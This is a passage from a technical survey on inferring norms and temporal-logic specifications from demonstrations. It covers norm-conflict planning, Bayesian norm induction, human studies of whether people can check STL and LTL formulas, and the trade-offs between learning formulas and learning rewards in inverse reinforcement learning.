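The sum is over the ignored moments t, the minimum is over all sets of moments whose removal makes the trace τ satisfy φ, and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, the violation cost is 1 + 0.9³ = 1.73 for a kitchen that is dirty only at moments 0 and 3, and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for one that is always dirty.

For m demonstrations, the score is

Σ Viol(φ, τᵢ) − m · Viol(φ, random behaviour)

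and lower is better. The formulas concern infinite traces, so the method assumes that the demonstrator acts at random after each recording ends.

This score depends only on what happened, which is unfair to an unlucky demonstrator. A second version uses the demonstrator's choices. It builds a policy that picks at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation, or among all actions if none were observed there, and compares that policy's expected violation cost with that of random behaviour.

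A genetic algorithm searches for formulas that combine a low score with few nodes. It starts with 100 formulas, then recombines and mutates their syntax trees for 50 generations. It returns every formula that no other formula beats on both measures, and the designer chooses among them. Kasenberg and Scheutz restricted the search to formulas that start with G and ran it 20 times for each test.

In the first test, an agent's goal was to be in a good state at all times, but its attempts to reach that state succeeded only 1% of the time. In 18 of the 20 runs, the outcome-based score led to "always false", a formula that nothing can satisfy. The choice-based score led to the correct formula, G good, in all 20 runs. G good was selected because it is short, even though longer formulas such as G(good ∨ X good) had better scores.

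The second test used a vacuum-cleaning robot with a small battery. Its true rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, G((X vacuum) U roomClean). The search never returned this formula, because G F roomClean was shorter and scored better. All 20 runs returned both G F roomClean and G roomClean. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that G roomClean describes the robot better than the true rule, since it is simpler and leads to the same behaviour. The room was never clean in the recordings, which ended with one unit of dirt left, so the method can infer a goal from progress towards it.

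The search took about 9 hours on average with the choice-based score, although the vacuum world has only 77 states. For each candidate formula, the program builds an automaton, combines it with the world and computes the cost of random behaviour. Neither test involved a social norm, because each had one agent with one objective and nobody else in the simulation expected anything of it.

### When norms conflict

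A robot with several norms may be unable to satisfy them all. A planner that maximises the probability of satisfying every norm then cannot distinguish between actions, because that probability is zero whatever the robot does. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead give each norm a weight w and let the robot suspend any norm at any time t, with a penalty of w · γ^t. The planner minimises the total expected penalty, so it tends to suspend the least important norms for the shortest time.

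Their example is another vacuum robot, with γ = 0.99 and four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people who are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

If a puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps, waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 and vacuuming it carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. Broken glass doesn't go away, and someone has a 1 in 8 chance of walking into it at each step. Leaving it for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000/8 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums up the glass even though this damages it.

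If the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone, interrupting carries a penalty of about 4 and leaving the glass forever carries a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 104 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. This decision depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. With γ = 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass would be 200 and the total 204, so the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz question whether a planner should discount future wrongs.

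The time and memory needed grow exponentially with the number of norms. The designer also has to supply the formulas and weights, although *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz) presents an algorithm that infers the weights of known norms from observed behaviour.

### Discussing norms with the robot

People can also question and change a robot's norms by talking to it. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot shopping for glasses and a watch with enough money for only one. One norm requires it to leave the store with both, but a more important norm forbids leaving with anything it hasn't paid for, so it buys only the glasses.

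If the user asks why the robot didn't bring everything, the system plans an alternative run in which it does and compares the rule violations in the two runs. The robot replies that it could have brought everything only by breaking a more important rule. If asked, it describes the alternative run and names the rule.

The user can add a norm with "you must not" and remove one with "you may". "Suppose" lets them try a change, and "make it so" then makes it permanent. Each spoken norm can contain only one temporal operator, G or F, applied to a simple combination of facts, so a user couldn't state the rule about washing a cup before leaving. New norms automatically take priority over old ones, and nothing stops a malicious user from removing the norm against stealing. The paper gives sample dialogues but no user study.

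### Learning the norms that a group shares

A newcomer can usually observe several people. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, assume that everyone follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. If agents with different interests all pass up the same opportunity, a shared norm may explain why.

They use a Markov game, which extends an MDP to several agents acting at once. The agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly when the river is dirty. Each agent has its own land and one of three roles: cleaner, farmer or egalitarian. Norms take two forms:

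- A prohibition forbids actions that have a certain effect, such as moving onto a cell that has apples and belongs to someone else.
- An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

For each of 68 candidate norms, the learner calculates how a planner that follows the norm would value each action. The likelihood of an action a in state s is then

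P(a | s, norm) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where Q is the planner's estimate of future reward minus penalties for violations, and the sum runs over the available actions, as in the maximum-causal-entropy likelihood from the gridworld.

An agent's restraint can be evidence of a norm. In a simplified example, an agent can either step onto a neighbour's land or stay put. Staying put is worth 0, and breaking a norm has a penalty of 1, as in the experiments.

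| Value of stepping there | Chance of staying put without a norm | With a norm | Increase in the odds of a norm if the agent stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (an obstacle) | 95% | 98% | × 1.03 |
| 0 (nothing there) | 50% | 73% | × 1.46 |
| 1 (an apple) | 27% | 50% | × 1.86 |
| 3 (several apples) | 5% | 12% | × 2.51 |

Evidence for a norm is stronger when an agent gives up more to follow it. The learner initially assigns each possible norm a probability of 5% and complies with a norm once its probability reaches 95%. Ten observations of agents passing up an apple would be enough to reach that threshold.

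### How norms spread and persist

In the first experiment, a learner watched three agents who followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error take millions. The exception was the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, to which the learner gave an average final probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner often inferred that there was no such norm.

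The learner also accepted many norms that nobody was following. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real (roughly four of 13). The share had been 47% after 75 steps, so more observation made it worse. The learner accepts false norms partly because it updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one. If agents clean the river when it is 30% dirty, the rules for 35% and 40% also gain support, although the 30% rule already explains the behaviour.

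With all five norms in force, fewer fields dried up and the agents collected more apples, mainly because of the cleaning obligations.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer. A prohibition on overharvesting survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to die out even with lifespans of 600 steps. A newcomer could learn the duties of its role only from the one other agent in that role. Agents also resampled which norms to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through and gave newcomers less to learn from.

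In the last experiment, three agents started without any norms. They tried out possible norms, took each other's trials as evidence, and came to agree on some. Many of these were pointless, such as "Don't move while facing east", which seems to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs. The published table gives 0.46%, which makes sense only as the fraction 0.46. The agents had no reason to drop such a rule, because they were built to dislike breaking any norm they believed in.

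### From what people do to what they ought to do

The pointless norms show how a group can come to treat a coincidence as a rule. An outside observer can also mistake a coincidence for a norm when the group has no such norm. One of the false norms in the first experiment was "don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty", which the agents never broke because they kept the river cleaner than that.

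Habits also mislead the learner. In the simplified example, an agent that stays off a neighbour's empty land gives up nothing, but each observation multiplies the odds that a norm exists by 1.46. After 16 observations, the learner would accept the norm. The robot that concluded the fork must be placed before the spoon made a similar mistake.

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) tries to distinguish norms from ordinary reasons for avoiding something. Its program infers an agent's goal, lists the other plans that would have achieved it, and looks for places that those plans pass through but people avoid. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, there may be a norm against it. The method assumes that the learner already knows about ordinary drawbacks, such as which roads have potholes. Without that knowledge, it could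 mistake a bad road for a forbidden one.

Oren and Meneguzzi also note that people may comply out of fear of punishment. A driver who slows down only where the police check speeds makes it look as if the limit applies only there. Everyone may also cross the street to avoid a violent neighbour, even though the detour is inconvenient and nobody thinks that walking past the house would be wrong.

Widespread violation, however, is evidence against a norm. In the apple example, the model predicts that 50% of agents will trespass if there is a norm and 73% if there isn't, so a trespassing rate above about 62% counts against the norm, even if every trespasser feels guilty. This follows from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's definition, under which something is a norm only if agents comply with it most of the time. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024)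 defines norms by what people conventionally encourage or discourage, so a norm can exist even if people rarely comply with it.

### Sanctions, costly restraint and testimony

By that definition, a learner should watch how people react to behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Sanctions are acts of approval or disapproval. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasises that they inform everyone who sees or hears about them, not only the person they target. A single scolding could reveal a norm that most people break. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments but suggest adding them as evidence.

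*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn norms this way. A model joins a simulated community, such as a café, that has one of 50 arbitrary norms. Some norms are temporal, such as visiting a certain zone before sitting down. A red X marks anyone who breaks the norm. After 200 steps, the model has to complete new tasks without breaking it. The models state their beliefs in ordinary language, so *NormGym* tests norm inference but doesn't produce temporal logic formulas.

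The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed the task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes, and in 90.7% when the researchers gave it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in learning the norm. The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but revised this inference only when it received a penalty itself.

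Li and colleagues also tested whether the model would mistake a habit for a norm. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, although its performance dropped on two of the eight. An observer can thus use sanctions to tell norms from habits, at least when every violation leads to an immediate, public penalty, as it did in this simulation.

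Real sanctions are less reliable. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) points out that people also punish by mistake, out of revenge, or in retaliation for an earlier punishment. Sanctions can also be scarce, and Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues note that learning from them is difficult when agents mostly comply.

Seeing people give up something they want helps a learner rule out coincidence and idle habit, but it can't distinguish a norm from fear, because the likelihood depends only on what the agent gave up, not on why. A learner could look at what people do when nobody is watching. If they still take the long way round a lawn at night, fear is a less likely explanation, though habit remains possible.

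Asking people can settle some of these cases quickly. Someone who always lays the fork first can say that the order doesn't matter, and a driver who speeds can say what the limit is. But people may describe the norms they would like to have, or disagree with each other, so a learner would have to treat what they say as fallible evidence. The dialogue system instead adopts whatever norm the user states.

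Even perfect evidence from behaviour and sanctions shows only what a community expects. Communities also enforce cruel norms, and a robot that learned one correctly would have no reason in that evidence to reject it. Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights could make a norm against injuring people override any local custom, and Kasenberg and colleagues suggest making some moral norms impossible to remove, but someone still has to decide which norms deserve this treatment.

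## Whether people can check a learned formula

Some of the mistakes in earlier examples are easy to see in the formula. One dinner-table formula had an extra rule about the fork and the spoon, and one air-combat formula required the friendly side to shoot down enemy fighters. Many researchers regard this readability as a safety advantage, because a person can catch a learned formula's mistakes before a robot acts on it, which is hardly possible with the weights of a neural network or a numerical reward. But the researchers who spotted these mistakes knew what to look for, and a user who has only the formula may not.

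Until recently, almost nobody had tested whether people can interpret temporal logic specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described these specifications as interpretable. Three cited social science research in support, and none had people other than the authors interpret the specifications. Human studies are also rare in explainable AI research more broadly. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with some form of human study, or 0.7%.

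### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults. Some came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and others from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw a gridworld map and a set of STL rules for the blue team in a game of capture the flag. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide what would happen if blue followed the rules exactly, and chose one of three answers:

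- The rules are valid, because every plan that follows them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can follow them.
- The rules are invalid, because some plan that follows them loses.

Each person judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. The rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They were 17 to 49 symbols long, a length MIT News (2023) described as no more than a paragraph of text. Participants earned a fixed payment plus 67 cents for each correct answer.

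### Looking for a way to lose

A smaller version of the game shows what a checker has to do. Suppose one blue robot starts at column 1, row 1 and wins if it reaches a flag at column 9, row 1 within 30 steps. A red player stands at column 5, row 3 and catches the robot if it comes within one square. The robot has two rules, with X for the column and Y for the row:

- EVENTUALLY (X = 9 AND Y = 1) from time 0 to time 30
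- ALWAYS (Y = 1) from time 0 to time 10

The obvious plan is to go straight along the bottom row, which keeps the robot two rows away from the red player and gets it to the flag at time 8. A checker who considers only this plan will answer "valid".

But the second rule expires after time 10, and nothing makes the robot move forward before then. It can step back and forth between the first two squares until time 10, then go up to row 2 and turn right. By time 15 it is directly below the red player and has lost. The rules still allow this path because it leads to the flag at time 20.

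To find the flaw, the checker has to imagine a robot that waits for no reason and then takes a needless risk. One losing run that obeys the rules shows that they are invalid, but showing that they are valid requires ruling out every such run. If the robot can move in four directions or stay put, there are up to 5³⁰ sequences of moves, or about 10²¹, so the checker has to reason about groups of runs rather than individual ones. Extending the second rule to time 30 would make this rule set valid. Moving the first rule's deadline to time 5 would make the rules impossible to follow, because the flag is eight steps away.

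### Worse than always answering "valid"

Participants answered an average of 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would average 33%. Half of the 60 rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would average 50%.

Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. In a safety check, this bias is worse than the opposite one because it lets dangerous specifications through.

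Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little, with a correlation of 0.28 with the score. Education was also a significant factor in the main analysis, although its correlation with the score was not significant on its own. The 13 people who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods had widely varying scores. They were highly confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

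Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the rules made no significant difference either. Researchers who search for the smallest consistent formula often assume, as Fahim and colleagues do, that it will be easier to understand. There was only a slight trend in that direction in the experiment, though all of its rule sets were fairly short.

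### Drawing runs before answering

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Siu was also part of this team. They borrowed a teaching method called active learning, in which students do something with the material as well as read it. (It is unrelated to the active learning in which a program chooses its own questions.)

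The 55 participants each had to answer "valid" or "invalid" for ten rule sets for a single blue robot. In the control condition, they only gave an answer. In the two active learning conditions, they first had to draw three winning runs to answer "valid", or one losing run to answer "invalid". In one of these two conditions, the software showed participants whether each run followed the rules and rejected any that did not.

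| Condition | People analysed | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No active learning | 13 | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Active learning | 15 | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | 15 | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out eight people who gave up and four who took part in a separate think-aloud test. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. Judging by the published figures, the effect of active learning with feedback could be anywhere from about −6 to +16 points.

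Participants were asked to draw runs that followed the rules. Without feedback, 34% of the runs broke them. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 runs. Many participants therefore had trouble working out what the rules allowed. But in the group without feedback, participants who wrongly approved a flawed rule set were more likely to have drawn runs that followed the rules than those who rejected it. They understood the rules well enough to draw winning runs but didn't notice that the rules also allowed a losing one.

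One participant described a better strategy: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged". Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than formal methods experts.

The rise in accuracy from 45% to 65% between the two experiments doesn't mean that people improved, because the 2024 participants chose between two answers instead of three and the analysis excluded those who gave up. The 2024 rules were also longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, and the game was different. In 2024, neither familiarity with formal methods nor the rules' actual validity significantly affected accuracy, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

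### Reading, predicting and judging

Someone can understand every symbol in a formula but be unable to predict which traces it permits. Predicting those traces is also different from judging whether they are what a person wants. In the example, most people could read "from time 0 to time 10" correctly without thinking of a robot that waits for the rule to expire.

Accuracy seems to fall when people have to do more than read a specification. Siu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer with students of Z, another specification language. The students were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

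*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could translate between LTL and English in both directions and match LTL formulas to traces. Participants tended to translate formulas into English well but made many mistakes when writing formulas. Researchers who already knew LTL made similar errors to students. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace questions and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, but people again had more difficulty when the correct answer was "no".

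A misreading can lead someone to approve the wrong formula. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. Some people think that *on* U *destination* requires the motor to stop on arrival, but the formula allows it to keep running. Someone who wants the motor to stop could therefore accept this formula by mistake.

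In both capture-the-flag experiments, the researchers supplied the intention, so everyone knew exactly what counted as winning. Neither experiment therefore fully tests the last step, judging whether a formula captures an intention. Few people have such a precise idea of a properly laid table, so judging a formula for that task could be even harder.

### Replies in defence of formulas

Both experiments required participants to consider every possible run, but checking a learned formula may often be easier. Someone reviewing the dinner-table formula could read it clause by clause and would notice "fork before spoon" without imagining a run. This helps people find rules that shouldn't be there, but it is much less helpful for finding missing ones, such as the lava rule, because nothing in a formula shows what has been left out.

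A formula's vocabulary also affects how easily people can check it. Hurley and colleagues deliberately wrote their rules in grid coordinates, because a rule such as "always stay more than two squares from the opponent" would have made the task trivial. Formulas whose propositions match what people care about may therefore be much easier to check than the experiments suggest. But some learned formulas resemble the coordinate rules. Siu and colleagues quote one that requires, among other things, that a signal *z* stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

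Formulas may still be easier to check than neural networks or reward functions. Neither experiment had a group that checked either of those, so the results don't show which of the three is safest to give to a human reviewer.

Another reply is that the participants had no tools. A model checker, a program that tests whether every permitted run has a given property, could find the losing run in the example almost instantly. On a 10 × 10 grid, it would need to examine only about 3,100 combinations of square and time, or twice that if it also records whether the robot has reached the flag. But someone would have to specify what to look for, in this case runs that come within one square of the red player. A person who can state that such runs are forbidden could add that requirement to the specification directly. Model checking is most useful when people can state a few things that must never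 happen but can't describe the whole task.

Hurley and colleagues also suggest automatically showing people the runs that barely satisfy the formula, which STL robustness can identify. But robustness depends only on the written rules, which in the example don't mention the red player. Every run that follows the rules scores exactly 0, like the legal rides under the full-stop rule, so the scores would not distinguish the losing run from the direct one.

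### Tests of example traces

The best recent evidence for a checking aid comes from *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026). It presents PICK, a tool for checking formulas written by a language model. PICK takes several candidate formulas and shows the person pairs of example traces chosen to tell them apart. The person labels each trace instead of reading the formulas. PICK eliminates a candidate only after two labels count against it. In pilot tests where one label was enough, many participants eliminated every candidate, including the correct one.

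They tested PICK on regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and on policies that set who may access a file or a computer. The table shows how many of the 50 people in each group reached the right answer.

| Task | Read the candidates | Labelled examples and saw the candidates | Labelled examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for words made of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60% | 72% |
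| Pattern for times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern for dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern for variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who labelled examples did better on every task than people who read the candidates, and on five of the seven tasks the improvement was significant for at least one of the two labelling groups. The result for dates may overstate the benefit, because the right answer was to reject every candidate, and careless labelling can also lead to that. In the policy tasks, people who labelled examples were two to four times as likely as those who read the candidates to end up with no policy, though this is still safer than accepting one that is subtly wrong.

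For LTL, 50 people with essentially no knowledge of the logic labelled traces of coloured lights without seeing any formulas. They arrived at the correct formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL had written correct formulas for the same descriptions 43% and 44% of the time. This comparison favours the novices, because the candidate formulas always included the correct one, whereas the trained people had to write it themselves. The results differed clearly on only one of the three tasks, "red is on in exactly one state".

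Prasad and colleagues report that the novices also had to label a median of 13 traces to choose among nine candidate formulas, 10 for seven and 8 for three. If every answer is correct, two well-chosen labels are enough for three candidates. Roy and Huang assume correct answers in their learning method and leave a study with human users to future work.

### Tests of inferred rules

There don't seem to be any published experiments in which people looked for errors in a temporal logic formula learned from demonstrations. The air-combat formulas mostly agreed with the expert's verdicts on the exercises used to learn them, but that doesn't show whether the expert could have found the formulas' flaws by reading them.

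The closest experiment is the box-packing study by Cuellar and colleagues, which concerns spatial rules. After giving demonstrations, participants wrote down their own rules, first in English and then in the formal language. They then saw two computer-generated arrangements, one based on rules inferred from their demonstrations and the other on the formal rules they had written. They tended to agree that the first arrangement matched their demonstrations and to disagree that the second did.

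On average, the inferred specifications contained 92% of the 12 original rules, the English descriptions 61% and the participants' own formulas 28%. The 28% is not surprising, because the participants had only just learned the formal language. They could apparently recognise behaviour from a specification that they could not have written. But they saw only one arrangement from each specification, and a single arrangement would rarely expose a rule that fails only in unusual cases.

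High ratings are weaker evidence that people can check a formula. *AutoSpec* (2026), which presents a tool that revises safety rules for AI agents using labelled traces, asked ten practitioners to rate the tool's rules. The rules averaged 4.97 out of 5 for interpretability, compared with 3.45 for a language model's explanations of its own verdicts. But the practitioners saw the correct label for each trace and did not have to find a faulty rule. The formal methods experts in the capture-the-flag experiment were confident too. The tool's rules also have no temporal operators, so the ratings may not apply to temporal logic formulas.

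Other aids still need testing. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes using language models to explain how each part of a formula corresponds to the original requirement, and pictures of timelines to show what the formula means. Both seem sensible, as did translating rules into English, which made no significant difference in a 2023 study. In the experiments reported in *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, showing people the smallest possible counterexample, a common practice in formal methods, helped in some cases and did harm in others.

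## Learning a formula compared with learning a reward

Shah and colleagues point out that most methods for learning from demonstrations infer a reward function or a policy instead of a formula. A reward function usually assigns a number to each state, and the robot tries to maximise the total. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue for formulas using an example in which a learned reward stops working after a small change to a gridworld.

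### A recharging tile disappears

They removed the water and drying tiles from their grid and ran maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on the demonstrations. The learner could attach rewards to three features: touching lava, reaching a recharging tile and being wet. They used a discount factor of 0.69, so a reward loses 31% of its value with each step of delay. A robot maximising the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they then removed the top-left recharging tile and kept the same reward and discount factor, the robot's best path went through lava, although a safe path to another recharging tile existed.

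Suppose, for example, that recharging gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, touching lava gives −2, and every other tile gives 0.

| Route | Steps | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearby recharging tile | 3 | 10 × 0.69³ = 3.29 |
| To the far tile, around the lava | 8 | 10 × 0.69⁸ = 0.51 |
| To the far tile, through lava at step 2 | 4 | 10 × 0.69⁴ − 2 × 0.69² = 1.31 |

The robot goes to the nearby tile if it can. Without that tile, the lava route scores higher than the safe one, because the safe route's four extra steps reduce the value of recharging by 77%, a loss larger than the lava penalty.

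In this example, either a lava penalty of 4 or a discount factor of 0.94 would keep the robot out of the lava. But optimal demonstrations in the original grid give no evidence for either, because the nearby tile is the best choice even without a lava penalty. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that searching for a discount factor that works would go against the aim of learning the task automatically.

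A better reward learner might avoid the failure. If no demonstration touches lava, the standard maximum-entropy likelihood keeps rising as the lava penalty grows, so a modest penalty results from a limit on the weights or from where the optimisation stopped. Without such a limit, the learner would end up with something close to a ban on touching lava.

Another option is to use the formula itself as the reward, which is 1 if the whole run satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The lava route then gets a reward of 0, whatever the discount factor. So the example shows a problem with adding up rewards tile by tile more than with rewards in general. Discounting can still favor a risky route. A four-step route with a 50% chance of touching lava would have an average discounted reward of 0.5 × 0.69⁴ = 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the safe eight-step route.

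The comparison is also uneven because the IRL learner had to infer from demonstrations how bad lava was, whereas the researchers gave the formula learner the lava rule and had it infer only the drying rule. They illustrate one failure in one grid and report no success rates. The example shows that a learned reward can fail in this way, but not how often it does or whether a formula learned from the same demonstrations would do better.

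The driving study by Karagulle and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of the two approaches, although its learners used people's comparisons of rides instead of demonstrations. The weighted formula predicted preferences between legal rides only slightly better than the Bradley–Terry model did. Its clear advantage on illegal rides came from traffic rules that the researchers had written in.

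### What formulas make easier

A reward that depends only on the current tile cannot express the drying rule, because a wet robot and a dry one would earn the same for reaching a recharging tile. A designer who knows the rule can add a "wet" flag to the state, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did for the IRL learner. But Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that when the task is unknown, the relevant parts of the past are unknown too. Adding flags for 20 past events, just in case, would multiply the number of states by about a million. A formula learner looks for the relevant events as part of its search.

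Formulas are also easier to combine than rewards, because joining them with "and" keeps every requirement. No rule for combining rewards is as reliable, and the result of adding them depends on their scales. Suppose one learned reward gives 1 for recharging, another gives −1 for recharging while wet, and the discount factor is 0.69 per step. A wet robot beside a recharging tile gets a total of 0 if it recharges at once and 0.69³ ≈ 0.33 if it dries off first and recharges three steps later, so it dries off.

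Multiplying the first reward by 10 doesn't change which behaviour is optimal for that reward alone, so optimal demonstrations of recharging can't show which scale is right. But when the scaled reward is added to the second reward, recharging wet earns 9 and drying off first earns 3.3, so the robot recharges wet.

Some methods combine rewards more carefully. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, these methods handle only simple "and" or "or" combinations, and guarantee only that the robot won't fall too far short of the best value for both rewards, so it could still enter the lava.

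"Never touch lava" means the same thing in every grid, even though it permits different runs in each. This holds only if the labelling function still identifies lava correctly. If the robot's camera doesn't recognise a darker kind of lava, the formula won't keep the robot out of it.

### What rewards make easier

If every route to a recharging tile crosses lava, the formula "recharge and avoid lava" gives a planner no reason to prefer crossing one lava tile to crossing ten. A reward ranks these routes. Weighted formulas and violation penalties can rank them too, but someone has to choose or learn the weights and penalties.

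Some goals, such as "run as fast as possible", have no natural threshold for success. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no specification can't express this goal, but suggest that "win the race" can have the same effect if the runner risks losing at every step. With a 5% risk per step, a runner who finishes in 10 steps wins 60% of the time and one who takes 20 steps wins 36% of the time, so the runner maximises the chance of winning by hurrying. Without such a risk, hurrying wouldn't make the runner more likely to satisfy the formula.

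Rewards also scale better to raw observations. Researchers have represented them with neural networks, which can in principle take camera images as input without anyone first defining "clean" or "plate". A small change in the network's weights usually changes the likelihood slightly, so the learner can follow the gradient. Replacing "until" with "eventually" in a formula is a discrete change with no gradient to follow, so formula learners have to search among such changes.

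However, IRL sometimes relies on human choices too. In the lava example, the researchers picked the three features. Shah and colleagues also note that extracting a task specification from a learned reward is hard.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Just as every trace satisfies the formula "true", every behaviour is optimal if the reward is 0 everywhere. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

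A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Ng and co-workers described in 1999. Choose any number Φ for each tile, and add this to the reward for every step:

γΦ(next tile) − Φ(current tile)

where γ is the discount factor. Along a path, each tile's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discounting makes the two cancel. On a path that never ends, only −Φ(first tile) is left, which is the same for every path from that tile. A learned reward can therefore contain large bonuses for tiles nobody cares about, as long as it takes them back one step later.

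Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards remain possible when the learner knows the probability π(a | s) of every action a in every state s. They assume a demonstrator who balances reward against entropy, with λ setting how random the choices are. The possible rewards are then

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(next state)]

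where v can be any function of the state. In a grid with 16 tiles and four actions, the reward consists of 64 numbers. The action probabilities on each tile add up to 1, so the demonstrator's behaviour supplies only 48 independent facts and leaves 16 numbers free.

If the robot stays in the same environment, this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for two standard models of a noisy demonstrator, all the remaining rewards rank every policy in the same order. For a perfectly optimal demonstrator, the remaining rewards all rank the same behaviour as best but can rank everything else differently, because someone who never makes a mistake doesn't show which mistakes are worse.

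The ambiguity matters when the robot moves to a new environment. Suppose walking along a ledge leads to a safe tile 90% of the time and into lava 10% of the time. The two rewards in the table have the same average, so an observer can't distinguish them by watching behaviour in this environment.

| Reward | Safe tile | Lava | Average with a 10% risk | Average with a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
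| A | 0 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
| B | −2 | 8 | −1 | 3 |

If the ledge were more slippery, a robot with reward A would keep away from it and a robot with reward B might seek it out. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change to the transition probabilities, however small, some of the rewards that fitted the old environment are as different from each other as possible in the new one. They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, if the robot's actions have some effect. These theorems don't explain the lava failure, where the robot moved in the same way and only the layout of the tiles changed.

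Observing the demonstrator in more than one setting can make the reward less ambiguous. Cao and colleagues show that observing two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different transition probabilities, can determine the reward up to a constant. With 16 tiles and four actions, the second demonstrator adds 16 unknowns but brings the number of equations to 64, which is usually enough to determine everything except the constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether a set of environments is sufficient, and conditions under which a robot can learn to act optimally in a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous.

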